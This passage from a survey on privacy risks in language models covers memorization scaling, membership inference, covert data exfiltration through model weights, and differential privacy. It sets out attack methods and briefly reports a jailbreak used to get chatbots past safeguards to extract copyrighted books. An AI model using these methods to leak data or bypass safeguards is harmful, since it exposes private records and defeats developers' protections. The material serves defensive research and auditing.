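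Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The share also rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and with the logarithm of the prompt length. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

Better guessing by larger models explains little of the increase in extraction with size. Given the same prompts, GPT-2, which had learned from a different collection of web pages, completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Larger versions of GPT-2 did little better than smaller ones, and the passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

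The effect of size was smaller on ordinary text. Given long prompts from a random sample of passages, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of the passages, while the smallest completed 4%, though the largest had 48 times as many parameters. The largest GPT-2 completed 2%. All four GPT-Neo models were trained on the same dataset, so the larger ones also had fewer training tokens per parameter.

### When the data matters more than size

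The pattern was less clear in other model families. Among the OPT models, whose training data overlaps with the Pile, larger models reproduced more of the Pile than smaller ones. But even the 66-billion-parameter OPT reproduced less than the smallest GPT-Neo, despite having about 500 times as many parameters. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and changed the mix of sources. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether these changes had reduced memorization or whether OPT had memorized other text instead.

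T5 learned to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. Among passages with 100 copies in the training data, a 3-billion-parameter T5 filled in every gap correctly in 3.5%, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size continued 53.6% correctly. The number of copies was also a less reliable predictor of how easily T5 could reproduce a passage. Many passages with about 140 copies were mostly blank space, which made that group easier to reproduce than some with more copies.

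Deduplication, which removes repeated text before training, reduces extraction but doesn't eliminate it. Carlini and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same web dataset with and without deduplication. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, exact deduplication cut the extractable share from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help with passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because practical deduplication methods miss some near-copies.

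Morris and colleagues removed duplicates more thoroughly, including the 1% to 2% of examples that became identical once cut to 64 tokens. Models trained on very few examples could complete all of them from a 32-token prompt. As the dataset grew, the extraction rate fell until it almost exactly matched the models' rate on text they had not trained on, so the correct completions on the largest datasets came from general patterns.

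This result is an average over small models and has exceptions, such as the string of Japanese words that one model could reproduce in full. Still, it suggests that much of the extraction from larger models depends on repeated text.

### Copies relative to the size of the dataset

*Hubble*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues, tested the effect of repetition by adding texts to the training data. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. The added texts included book passages, biographies, chats and exam questions. The researchers chose at random how many times each text would appear, from zero to 256, so differences between the texts can't explain why the models better remembered the ones repeated more often.

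When passages were repeated the same number of times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger dataset memorized less on nearly every test. A password that appears once is therefore at less risk in a large dataset than in a small one. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data this way, alongside deduplication.

Forgetting may explain part of this effect, because more unrelated text separates the copies in a larger dataset. In another experiment, the researchers added all the copies during one part of training. A 1-billion-parameter model given the copies only in the first quarter of training did not retain them at the end. A model given them only in the last quarter retained more than one given them throughout.

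Increasing model size increased memorization, the opposite of the effect of enlarging the dataset. After training on 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the smaller one at the same number of copies of a text, and its memorization was measurable with fewer copies. But it also had only 62.5 training tokens per parameter, compared with 500 for the smaller model. Enlarging the dataset changes both the relative frequency of a text and the number of tokens per parameter, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters more.

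Even a modest number of copies can expose personal data. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on the smaller dataset and a biography appeared 16 times during training, an attacker who already knew enough about the person could recover further details with nearly 100% accuracy.

### More memorization, but less per parameter

Pythia is a family of eight models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. In *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used Pythia to measure how efficiently models memorize. They gave each model 32 tokens from a passage and counted the passage as memorized if the output contained more than half of the distinct tokens in the next 32. The count rose from about 59,000 passages for the smallest model to 176,000 for the largest. The largest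 model had 171 times as many parameters but memorized only about three times as many passages, so the number of passages memorized per parameter fell by a factor of about 57.

That criterion is very loose, because the tokens can be in any order and common words count. In one test that used it, every model reached 19% to 22%, with no clear ranking by size. When a stricter test required more than half of the five-token sequences to match, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reached about 3%, while the 160-million-parameter model stayed below 1%. Efficiency fell as model size increased under the stricter criteria too.

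This fall is consistent with a roughly fixed storage capacity per parameter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models use more of their parameters for other abilities. A fixed set of test passages also limits the count for models of any size.

### Combining several models and prompts

*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi) studies an attacker who can try several versions of a model, using Pythia models of five sizes and checkpoints saved at different points in training. It counts a passage as extracted if any version reproduces it in response to any of several prompts.

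Combining checkpoints raised the extraction rate to up to 1.5 times the rate for a single checkpoint. Varying two factors at once, such as model size and prompt length, raised it to two to three times the rate of the basic attack. Models trained on deduplicated data leaked less, but combining attacks still increased the leakage.

All five model sizes could reproduce most of the extracted passages, but each also reproduced some that no other did. A developer who releases a smaller version of a model may therefore expose text that the larger one would not reproduce. The combined extraction rate stayed high even without the largest model. On a limited budget, an attacker could recover more from several cheaper setups than from the largest model with the longest prompt.

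More and colleagues also tried to recover 2,000 pieces of personal information from the Pile. The best single model produced 22% of them, the five model sizes together produced 31%, and several checkpoints together produced 33%. These figures include details that a model could have guessed from the context, and extra attempts allow more lucky guesses. The researchers could check answers against the training data, but a real attacker might get several conflicting phone numbers and not know which was right.

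Membership inference can help an attacker choose between possible answers. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, use it while the model is writing. Their method, membership decoding, looks for tokens that the target model finds much more probable than a small reference model does. If the target gives a token probability f and the reference gives it probability h, the score at the paper's default setting is

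4f / (3h + 1)

In the four-token secret example, the target model assigned a probability of 45% to the wrong first token and 40% to the right one. If the reference model assigns them 50% and 5%, the wrong token scores 0.72 and the right one 1.39. Membership decoding therefore picks the right token, which greedy decoding would miss.

Chen and Shokri tested Pythia models on the last ten tokens of passages from the Pile. For each passage, they counted how many of those tokens were not the model's first choice given the correct preceding text. The average count fell as model size increased from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's first choices matched all ten tokens in 10.5% of passages and nine of the ten in another 8.2%.

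When one token in a passage was not the model's first choice, membership decoding recovered an average of 4.9% of the passages from the 1-billion-parameter model, 9.1% from the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 7.2% from the 12-billion-parameter model. With two such tokens, it recovered under 1%. It also failed on about an eighth of the passages that greedy decoding gets right, which roughly cancelled the gains, so an attacker would do best to use both methods. The attack needs the probabilities of several possible tokens at each step, so a service can block it by returning only the most probable token.

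At least one such token appears in 89.5% of passages, which Chen and Shokri describe as partially memorized. This description overstates the leakage, because a good language model can predict many tokens in a passage it has never seen.

### Extracting whole books

In 2025, A. Feder Cooper, Mark Lemley and colleagues used probabilistic extraction to test more than a dozen open-weight models for memorized text from dozens of books. Most models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel and George Orwell's *1984*.

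A novel takes up less than a megabyte, so the model can easily store a few of them. Popular novels probably also appear many times online, in full or in quotations. The *Hubble* experiments support this explanation. When Wei and colleagues controlled the number of copies, the 1-billion-parameter model memorized passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter model showed only minor differences.

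In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues showed that the safeguards on commercial chatbots did not reliably prevent the extraction of training text. They asked four chatbots to continue the opening of a book, then repeatedly asked for more. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the safeguards, and GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue.

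These results are weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the developers had not published parameter counts for most of these models and the researchers used different settings for each. A model may also score low because it refused to answer, even if the text is still stored in its weights.

### Model size in fine-tuning

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) measured extraction from five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for one epoch on a million 128-token texts, then prompted it with 50 tokens and checked the next 50. They left out texts that the original model could already reproduce.

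The extraction rate was roughly proportional to Nᵇ, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent b depended on the data:

| Fine-tuning data | Exponent b | 95% confidence interval | Increase in rate for 10 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (FineWeb) | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 6.8 times |
| Code (The Stack) | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.72 | 2.7 times |
| Chatbot conversations (WildChat) | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 | 2.5 times |

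The rate rose fastest for web pages but started very low. In one test of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rate was 0.04% for web pages, 3.7% for code and 4.9% for conversations.

In the GPT-Neo experiments, a tenfold increase in parameters added a fixed number of percentage points to the rate, but here it multiplied the rate. The exact form of the relationship here is uncertain because there were only five model sizes, with a single run for each of the two largest. The GPT-Neo sample also contained far more repeated text, so the two results needn't conflict.

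The largest Qwen model also memorized between 93% and 95% of the texts that the smallest one memorized. A company can therefore use a small model to identify some of the texts at risk in a larger one, although the larger model will memorize many others.

Borkar and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which texts a model would memorize, using measurements taken from the model before fine-tuning. Removing the 10% of texts with the highest predicted risk cut the extraction rate for code from 3.7% to 1.9% and reduced it to zero for web pages. Removing a random 10% made little difference.

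The effect of size also depends on when training stops and on the learning rate. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on student essays, job applications and medical cases. They measured how well an attacker could distinguish sensitive details in the training data from similar details outside it. Larger models tended to memorize more when training continued past the point of lowest loss on held-out data, but size had no consistent effect when training stopped there. On the essays, the largest model memorized the most when every model used the same learning rate, but the least when it used a lower rate than the others. Borkar and colleagues used the same learning rate for every size, so their exponents may not apply to a developer who adjusts the rate for each size.

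Early stopping protects unusual details the least. In one test, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues put 20 random four-digit numbers, each linked to a different job applicant, in a fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples. The models memorized these numbers better than when they trained on the 20 examples alone. Training on the other 1,980 examples kept lowering the held-out loss for several more epochs, so the models trained on the numbers more times before stopping.

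### Why membership and extraction can disagree

An attacker can detect that a model trained on a text without being able to extract the text. Hayes and colleagues found that the texts LiRA flagged most strongly were hard to extract, and that LiRA's success did not correlate with the success of extraction. In one of Morris and colleagues' experiments, a simple loss threshold identified members with an F1 score of 0.97, yet the extraction rate was zero.

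Membership inference depends on how much training changed the probability of a text, while extraction requires the probability itself to be high. Suppose a model's average loss per token on a 50-token passage is 2.5 if it has not trained on the passage and 2.0 if it has. Training then makes the passage e²⁵, or about 72 billion, times more probable. An attacker with good reference models might easily detect the difference. But the probability of producing the whole passage is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴³, so no realistic number of attempts would extract it.

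A model can also reproduce text it was not trained on. GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, completed some passages from it because they were easy to predict. Reproducing a text is therefore strong evidence that it was in the training data only if a model not trained on the text would be unlikely to produce it.

Extraction and membership inference both succeed when the training data contains enough copies of a text. In the larger *Hubble* model trained on 500 billion tokens, a membership attack using a loss threshold had an AUC of 0.54 for passages from little-known books that appeared once, 0.73 for those repeated 16 times and almost 1 for those repeated 64 times. Wei and colleagues also found that changes in loss revealed memorization at fewer copies than exact reproduction did. An audit that tests only for extraction can therefore miss texts that a membership attack would detect.

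## Hiding training data inside a model's weights

If a data owner trains a model with someone else's code, the code's author can hide chosen training records in the model's weights and read them back after the model is released. This can leak far more data than the model would memorize on its own. The amount of data that can be hidden grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and much of it fits in digits of the weights that the model barely uses. Overwriting or rounding those digits destroys the hidden data and barely affects the model. Data hidden by some newer methods survives this, but those methods store less data or return only approximate copies.

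### Training code as a covert channel

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) studies a data owner who runs an outside supplier's training code on a secure computer. The code can't reach the internet, and the supplier sees neither the data nor the training. When training ends, the owner checks the model's accuracy, erases everything else and releases the model. Since only the model leaves the computer, malicious code uses it as a covert channel for the training data. The supplier later downloads the weights or, if the owner offers the model only as a service, queries it.

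Someone who tampers only with a model's starting weights has limited control over which examples they capture. Training code can read the whole dataset and choose what to keep. Song and colleagues tested four methods:

1. Low-order bits: a weight of 0.731905 works almost as well as one of 0.731284, so the code replaces the last digits of each trained weight with part of a message.
2. Signs: a positive weight stands for 1 and a negative one for 0. During training, a penalty pushes each weight towards the sign that the message requires.
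3. Correlated values: a different penalty makes the weights rise and fall with the data, such as the brightness of successive pixels, so the weights become a rough, rescaled copy of the images.
4. Extra labelled inputs: the code adds made-up examples whose labels spell out the message. In a two-class task, the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1 can stand for a brightness of 11 on a scale from 0 to 15. The author later sends the model the same inputs and reads the message from its answers.

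The method that uses extra inputs is the only one that works when the author can't see the weights. The table shows the results for a network of about 460,000 parameters that predicts gender from photos of faces.

| Method | Amount hidden | Average pixel error (0 to 255) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | 9.2 million bits | 0 | −0.11 |
| Signs | 25 images | 0.15 | +0.01 |
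| Correlated values | 200 images | 15.0 | −0.16 |
| Extra labelled inputs | 17 images | 11.4 | −0.50 |

Each small greyscale image takes 20,000 bits, so the low-order bits of the weights had room for 460 images even without compression. A text classifier with 2.6 million parameters carried 57 million bits, enough for 70% of its training documents after compression, and its accuracy hardly changed.

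Accuracy fell more on tasks with more classes. Extra inputs lowered the accuracy of a network that recognises 530 people by up to 3.7 points. On CIFAR-10, correlated values lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, and the recovered images had an average pixel error of 30.

### Space in the file and capacity to learn

At one bit per parameter, a billion-parameter model can hold 125 megabytes of hidden data, enough for more than a hundred novels. The limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter applies only to what a model learns. Code that writes directly into the model file can use every bit the model doesn't need, which was 20 of the 32 bits in each parameter of the gender classifier. Ordinary training leaves most of this space free, since higher precision barely increases how much a model can learn.

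A model's capacity limits how many extra labelled inputs it can learn. The 17 hidden faces took 170,000 bits, roughly 0.4 bits per parameter. To test the effect of size, Song and colleagues varied the number of filters in one layer of another face classifier from 16 to 112 and gave every version 11,000 extra inputs. The larger and smaller networks were about equally accurate on real faces, but the smaller ones learned the made-up labels much less well. Accuracy on the real task is therefore a poor measure of a model's spare capacity. Because every version had the same amount of data, the test doesn't separate the effect of total size from that of size relative to the data.

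In *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023) measured the steganographic capacity of ten types of model, which is the amount of data that someone can hide in a model without noticeably changing it. They trained each model to classify malicious software, then overwrote more and more of the low-order bits of its weights with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* until accuracy fell by 1%. The table shows five of the models.

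| Model | Weights | Usable bits per weight | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,560 | 22 | 7 KB |
| Support vector machine | 26,703 | 27 | 90 KB |
| Small convolutional network | 1.5 million | 20 | 3.7 MB |
| VGG16 | 14.7 million | 20 | 36.8 MB |
| InceptionV3 | 23.9 million | 14 to 25 | 44.7 MB |

The number of weights varies more than 9,000-fold across these models, while the usable bits per weight vary less than twofold. Total capacity is the product of the two, so it depends almost entirely on the number of weights. The models also differ in design, but this conclusion doesn't require a controlled comparison because it follows from how capacity is calculated.

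These figures don't carry over to most large language models, because developers usually release their weights with 16 bits or fewer, and a 16-bit weight can't have 20 spare bits. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding data in the lowest bits failed on a 500-million-parameter Qwen model because its 16-bit format was too coarse. A large model still has a lot of room for hidden data in total, but less per parameter than the early experiments suggest.

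### Carrying images

In *Transpose Attack*, Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023) trained image classifiers that output stored training images when run backwards. The attacker reverses the order of the layers and transposes their weight matrices, and the same weights then turn a list of index numbers into the images. Fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks memorized tens of thousands of images this way, and in some cases whole datasets.

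The method may work less well on harder tasks. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (Thellier, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to a chest X-ray classifier and hid 100 images. The classifier's AUC on its medical task fell from 0.76 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, so an owner who checked the model would probably have rejected it.

Thellier and colleagues' own attack assumes a researcher who is allowed to train models on a medical platform but not to export scans. The researcher compresses each slice of a scan to 512 numbers and puts them among the model's starting weights. Normal training then changes these numbers only moderately. After exporting the model, the researcher feeds the numbers to an image generator to get the scans back. A 30-megabyte model with about 7.8 million parameters could hold up to 99 brain scans of 153 slices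 each.

The model can hold so many scans because the generator, which can stay on the attacker's computer, already contains the general appearance of a brain. The model only has to store what distinguishes one slice from another. As in gradient inversion with a generator, some recovered details may not come from the patient. The team didn't test whether the copies could identify patients or support a diagnosis.

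With a tenth of the parameters used for hiding, recovered brain scans scored 83% on structural similarity and liver scans scored 53%, where 100% means identical to the originals. The model's score for outlining brain tumours fell from 77.0 to 73.9 out of 100. The researchers varied the share of parameters that carried data from zero to all, but didn't vary the size of the model.

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes GradLock, an attack that produces much closer copies. The malicious code writes images into some of the weights before training and keeps those weights fixed while the others adapt to them. The attack hid 100 images at a time in three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, and recovered them almost perfectly. The standard settings left room for about 146 images.

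Kim and colleagues varied the size of the final layers and measured the effect on accuracy, but not on the number of images hidden. Accuracy fell by more than 7 or 8% in some versions with three or four narrow layers, while wide layers lost little. Many of the weights in a wide layer are apparently not needed to keep accuracy high.

### Carrying settings and secrets in language models

The white-box attack in *(A)iSpy* hides training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, instead of training data. A tampered software library writes these settings into the model's weights as a 14-bit message. Rahaman and colleagues tested the attack on five language models, from DistilGPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, in 19 combinations of model and dataset with three runs each. They recovered every bit in all 57 runs. The message was always 14 bits long, so the tests don't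 measure how much more a larger model could carry.

This method trades capacity for reliability. It spreads each bit over 1,024 weights, so small random changes to individual weights largely cancel out, reducing the noise in the average by a factor of √1,024, or 32. At that rate, a billion-parameter model could carry about 122 kilobytes, roughly a thousandth of what it could carry at one bit per parameter.

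Li and colleagues tested an attack that uses malicious code packaged with a downloaded language model. While a company fine-tunes the model, the code looks for strings such as access keys and phone numbers, and trains the model to repeat them when the attacker asks. The researchers planted about 170 to 850 artificial secrets in collections of emails, medical questions and program code. By querying the finished model, they recovered over 98% of the secrets exactly from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. That model scored within 3% of a cleanly trained one on its intended tasks. Three other models with 7 to 8 billion parameters leaked at similar rates.

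Model size made a difference when there were more secrets:

| Secrets as a share of training tokens | Recovered from the 3B model | Recovered from the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68% | 67% | 85% |
| 0.82% | 17% | 47% |

Both models were trained on the same medical data, so the larger one had more parameters per training token. They also come from different Llama releases.

Recovery rates seem to fall because it is hard to learn so many separate answers in a short training run. Storage space is probably not the limit, since a thousand secrets of 100 bits each would take only 12.5 kilobytes and even a small LoRA adapter can store megabytes. Repetition was essential, as in ordinary memorization. When the researchers turned off the part of the code that trained repeatedly on each secret, recovery fell from 99.75% to zero.

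### Overwriting and rounding the weights

A data owner can defeat the low-order-bit method by filling those bits with random noise before releasing the model, as Song and colleagues suggested. If an attacker can overwrite the bits without harming the model, the owner can do the same.

In *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with several others on four transformers of 86 to 125 million parameters, two for text and two for images. They hid a file in the lowest 19 bits of 32-bit weights, applied each countermeasure and measured the percentage of hidden bits they could still read correctly, which would be 50% by guessing.

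| Countermeasure | Bits read correctly afterwards |
|---|---|
| Overwriting the low bits (GrayShield) | 50.3% |
| Overwriting the low bits with one fixed pattern | 50.0% |
| Rounding the weights to 8 bits | 50.1% |
| Brief fine-tuning on clean data | 54.7% |
| Adding random noise | 68.5% |
| Changing selected weights | 90.0% |
| Flipping random bits | 97.3% |

These all changed average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. GrayShield took about 0.05 seconds per model, rounding about 0.9 seconds, and fine-tuning 13 seconds.

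Overwriting has the strongest guarantee, because the new bits don't depend on the message. Nothing remains in them for an attacker to decode, even with error correction. Fine-tuning can leave a trace. If a share p of the bits survives correctly and the errors are random, each bit can still carry

1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is zero at 50% and about 0.006 at 54.7%. With 19 bits in each of tens of millions of weights, the remainder could still add up to about a megabyte.

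The guarantee covers only the overwritten bits. Data in the signs or the higher digits survives, as does anything the model has learned. Rounding to 8 bits left learned facts intact in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, so it should also leave most of what a model learned from extra labelled inputs. GrayShield's tests covered only 32-bit weights, and the researchers haven't shown that a lower-precision model would keep its accuracy.

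### Noise, pruning and further training

Studies disagree about whether adding random noise to the weights reliably destroys hidden data. Amit and colleagues consider a small amount enough to defeat methods that hide data in the low-order bits, while Foundjem and colleagues found that its effect varied widely between tests. The studies may differ partly because they define success differently. A few errors can make a compressed or encrypted file useless, so noise may ruin the file even when most of its bits are still readable. An attacker who adds redundancy could tolerate more errors.

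Methods that store approximate values degrade more gradually. Thellier and colleagues fine-tuned their brain-scan model with a procedure designed to remove hidden data. The recovered scans' similarity to the originals fell from 83% to 68%, and the model's tumour score dropped by 2.6 points. Even rounding the weights to 4 bits blurred the scans without erasing them. An older bit-level method produced sharper copies at first, but these deteriorated badly under the same treatments.

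Kim and colleagues found that faces hidden by GradLock remained identifiable after 8-bit rounding. Removing 30% of the weights took away some of the colour but left the outlines. Another 20 epochs of training added visible noise. That training used a very low learning rate, which moves the weights only slightly, so the test doesn't rule out stronger retraining as a defence.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, differentially private training reduced the recovery of secrets to zero, but it also eliminated more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning on tasks where the model needed to learn new skills. The owner also has to enforce private training with trusted software, because malicious code inside the model could otherwise switch it off.

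### Reordering the neurons

Many methods require the attacker to read the weights in a known order. An owner can rearrange the weights without changing what the model does. If two neurons in a layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer still receives the same total.

The order of a layer's neurons can itself carry a message. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, enough to encode log₂(n!) bits. Three neurons have six orders, which can encode about 2.6 bits, while 4,096 neurons can encode about 43,000 bits, or about 5 kilobytes. Wider layers therefore hold more, but hiding one bit in each weight of a square layer 4,096 neurons wide would store 2 megabytes. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses neuron order and notes that the message doesn't survive pruning or rounding. Randomly shuffling the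 neurons before release would also erase it.

Thellier and colleagues suggest reordering neurons as a defence against their attack, because it would scramble the compressed scans, but they haven't tested it. It should also disrupt GradLock, which relies on its images being at fixed positions. Reordering would not stop attacks through queries, because the model's answers stay the same. It should not stop the transpose attack on a fully connected network either, because the backward calculation also stays the same.

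### Looking for statistical traces

Hidden data can change the distribution of a model's weights. Song and colleagues found that the correlated-value method visibly changed the distribution and that the sign method moved the weights closer to zero. Adding extra labelled inputs made no visible difference. An owner also has to know what a normal model's weights look like to recognise an anomaly.

Kim and colleagues compared ten clean and ten GradLock models for each of three image datasets, and concluded that standard statistical checks could not easily distinguish them. On one dataset, however, the standard deviation of the weights was 0.214 in the clean models and 0.106 in the altered ones, a twofold difference that an auditor with clean models for comparison might well notice. GradLock's design also allows a simpler check, which is to save the model at two points during training and look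 for a large block of weights that did not change.

Thellier and colleagues compared their models with clean ones trained in the same way. The weight distributions differed by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale where zero means identical, so a check of overall statistics would probably miss the hidden scans. Few auditors would have a matching clean model to compare against.

A check designed for a particular attack can work better, especially because the owner has the training data. For the transpose attack, Amit and colleagues propose running the model backwards and searching for an input that produces something close to a real training image. An ordinary model shouldn't have such an input, so finding one suggests tampering. The images used in the check don't have to be the ones the attacker stored.

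### Auditing and restricting the code

Inspecting the training code could stop all of these methods before they access the data, but reviewers may not recognise them because weight penalties and extra training examples are both normal in machine learning. Counting the examples may help. Song and colleagues' face experiments used one to six times as many made-up inputs as real ones, although ordinary data augmentation can also enlarge a dataset this much.

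Kim and colleagues gave 30 final-year software students a face-recognition task with GradLock hidden in the supplied code. Five tried to inspect the code, and one found the problem with the help of an AI code reviewer. The students had little experience of deep learning, so the result is better evidence about casual users than about professional auditors.

Automated reviews also failed in Li and colleagues' tests. Four security scanners raised no alerts, and none of 30 reviews by two AI models identified data theft. The prompts asked for a routine security review and didn't mention hidden data. The one review that the paper reproduces did rate the code's unusual handling of gradients as a high risk, but mistook it for an attempt to stabilise training. A company that refused to run any unexplained change to gradients would have rejected this code without knowing its purpose. The attack also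 lengthened training by about 14%, which an owner could notice by timing a run with trusted code.

As Rahaman and colleagues point out, a digital signature confirms which package someone installed but doesn't show what the package does to the weights during training.

Li and colleagues recommend that companies stop running code supplied with downloaded models by default. This would rule out many popular models, since nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models they surveyed on Hugging Face required such code. They also recommend monitoring gradients and removing passwords and access keys from the data before training. Any credentials removed are protected even if the malicious code goes undetected, but this can't protect medical images or other records that the model has to learn from.

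## What differential privacy costs as models grow

Regularization and deduplication reduce leakage on average, but neither guarantees protection for a particular record. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one record can change the result of training, regardless of model size or attack. It requires adding random noise during training, which makes models less accurate and greatly increases the compute needed. Large pre-trained models lose surprisingly little accuracy to this noise during fine-tuning. In pre-training, the best model size is far smaller with the noise than without it. Google's VaultGemma, the best-known model pre-trained with DP, has 1 billion parameters and performs about as well as a model trained without DP five years earlier.

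### A limit that holds at any size

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which researchers often set near one divided by the number of records.

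A membership inference attack turns a trained model into a verdict on a record. The models that lead it to answer "member" form one such set O. Their probability is the attack's true-positive rate if the record was in the data and its false-positive rate if it wasn't. Any attack must therefore obey a bound that Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) give in *That which we call private*:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

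With ε = 1 and an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, plus δ. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. The bound holds even against an attacker who has the weights and unlimited computing power.

The protection weakens quickly as ε rises:

| ε | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR, ignoring δ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

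Differential privacy limits extraction in the same way. If a model trained without a record would output it with a probability of one in a billion, training on the record with ε = 1 can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in a billion, plus δ.

An auditor can also use the bound in reverse, as *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains. If an attack achieves a given TPR and FPR, ε is at least ln((TPR − δ) / FPR), apart from statistical error. LiRA found 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.1%, so any training procedure that leaks this much has an ε of at least about 4.4. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one might succeed.

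### How private training works

The standard method is DP-SGD, which Abadi, Chu and colleagues developed for neural networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch in which every record has the same small chance of appearing.
2. Calculate the gradient g on each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖).
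4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
5. Divide by the batch size B and update the weights.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

If the clipping threshold C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays the same. Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, and the noise hides changes of that size. Without clipping, one unusual record could have a gradient large enough to stand out from any fixed amount of noise.

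The running total depends on the noise, the number of steps, the share of records in each batch and the mathematics used to calculate it. Erlingsson and colleagues analysed one simple classifier in several ways. The most basic method gave an ε of 8,421 and a more refined one gave 10, though the classifier's actual leakage was the same. A reported ε is an upper limit, so a high one may partly reflect a crude analysis.

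Once noise is added to the gradient, no later calculation can weaken the privacy guarantee, a property that *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) calls immunity to post-processing. The guarantee therefore covers the finished model and anything later derived from it. But in federated learning, it protects clients from the server only if the noise is added before the server sees their gradients.

Clipping also creates a memory problem for large models. At 32 bits per number, the gradient of a billion-parameter model on one example takes 4 gigabytes, so storing separate gradients for 1,000 examples would take 4 terabytes. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) introduced ghost clipping, which calculates each gradient's length without storing the gradient. It uses almost as little memory as ordinary training but requires an extra backward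 pass through the model.

### Why noise seemed to rule out large models

DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter's gradient. With p parameters, the noise vector's expected squared length is p · σ²C², so its length is about σC√p. That is 1,000σC for a million parameters and about 31,600σC for a billion. The length of one example's clipped gradient is at most C, regardless of model size.

Theory also gave reason for pessimism. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014), Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved lower bounds on the error of private training for convex problems, which are much simpler than neural networks. In the worst case, the extra error for a model with p parameters trained on n records is proportional to √p / (nε). Quadrupling the parameters doubles this error, and offsetting the increase takes twice as many records.

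A large batch helps because step 5 divides the noise by the batch size, B. VaultGemma's developers used a σ of 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 sequences. For a model with a billion parameters, the noise in the sum is about 19,400C long, and division reduces it to about 0.04C. With a batch of 1,000, the noise after division would be about 19C, while the average gradient can be at most C long.

The benefit is smaller than this comparison suggests. A larger batch uses each record more often, so it needs a higher σ for the same ε, although the noise in the average gradient still falls. The average gradient may also be much shorter than C, because the gradients of different examples point in different directions.

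### Fine-tuning with few useful directions

In 2021, Li, Tramèr and colleagues showed that large pre-trained models could do well under DP. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes of BERT-style models, and the larger ones performed better at the same privacy budget. At ε = 3, the base version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 82.5% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and the large version scored 86.4%. They tuned the training settings on the smallest model in each family and reused them, so the tuning didn't favour the larger ones. They found that much of the earlier poor performance under DP came from using the small batches and low learning rates of ordinary fine-tuning.

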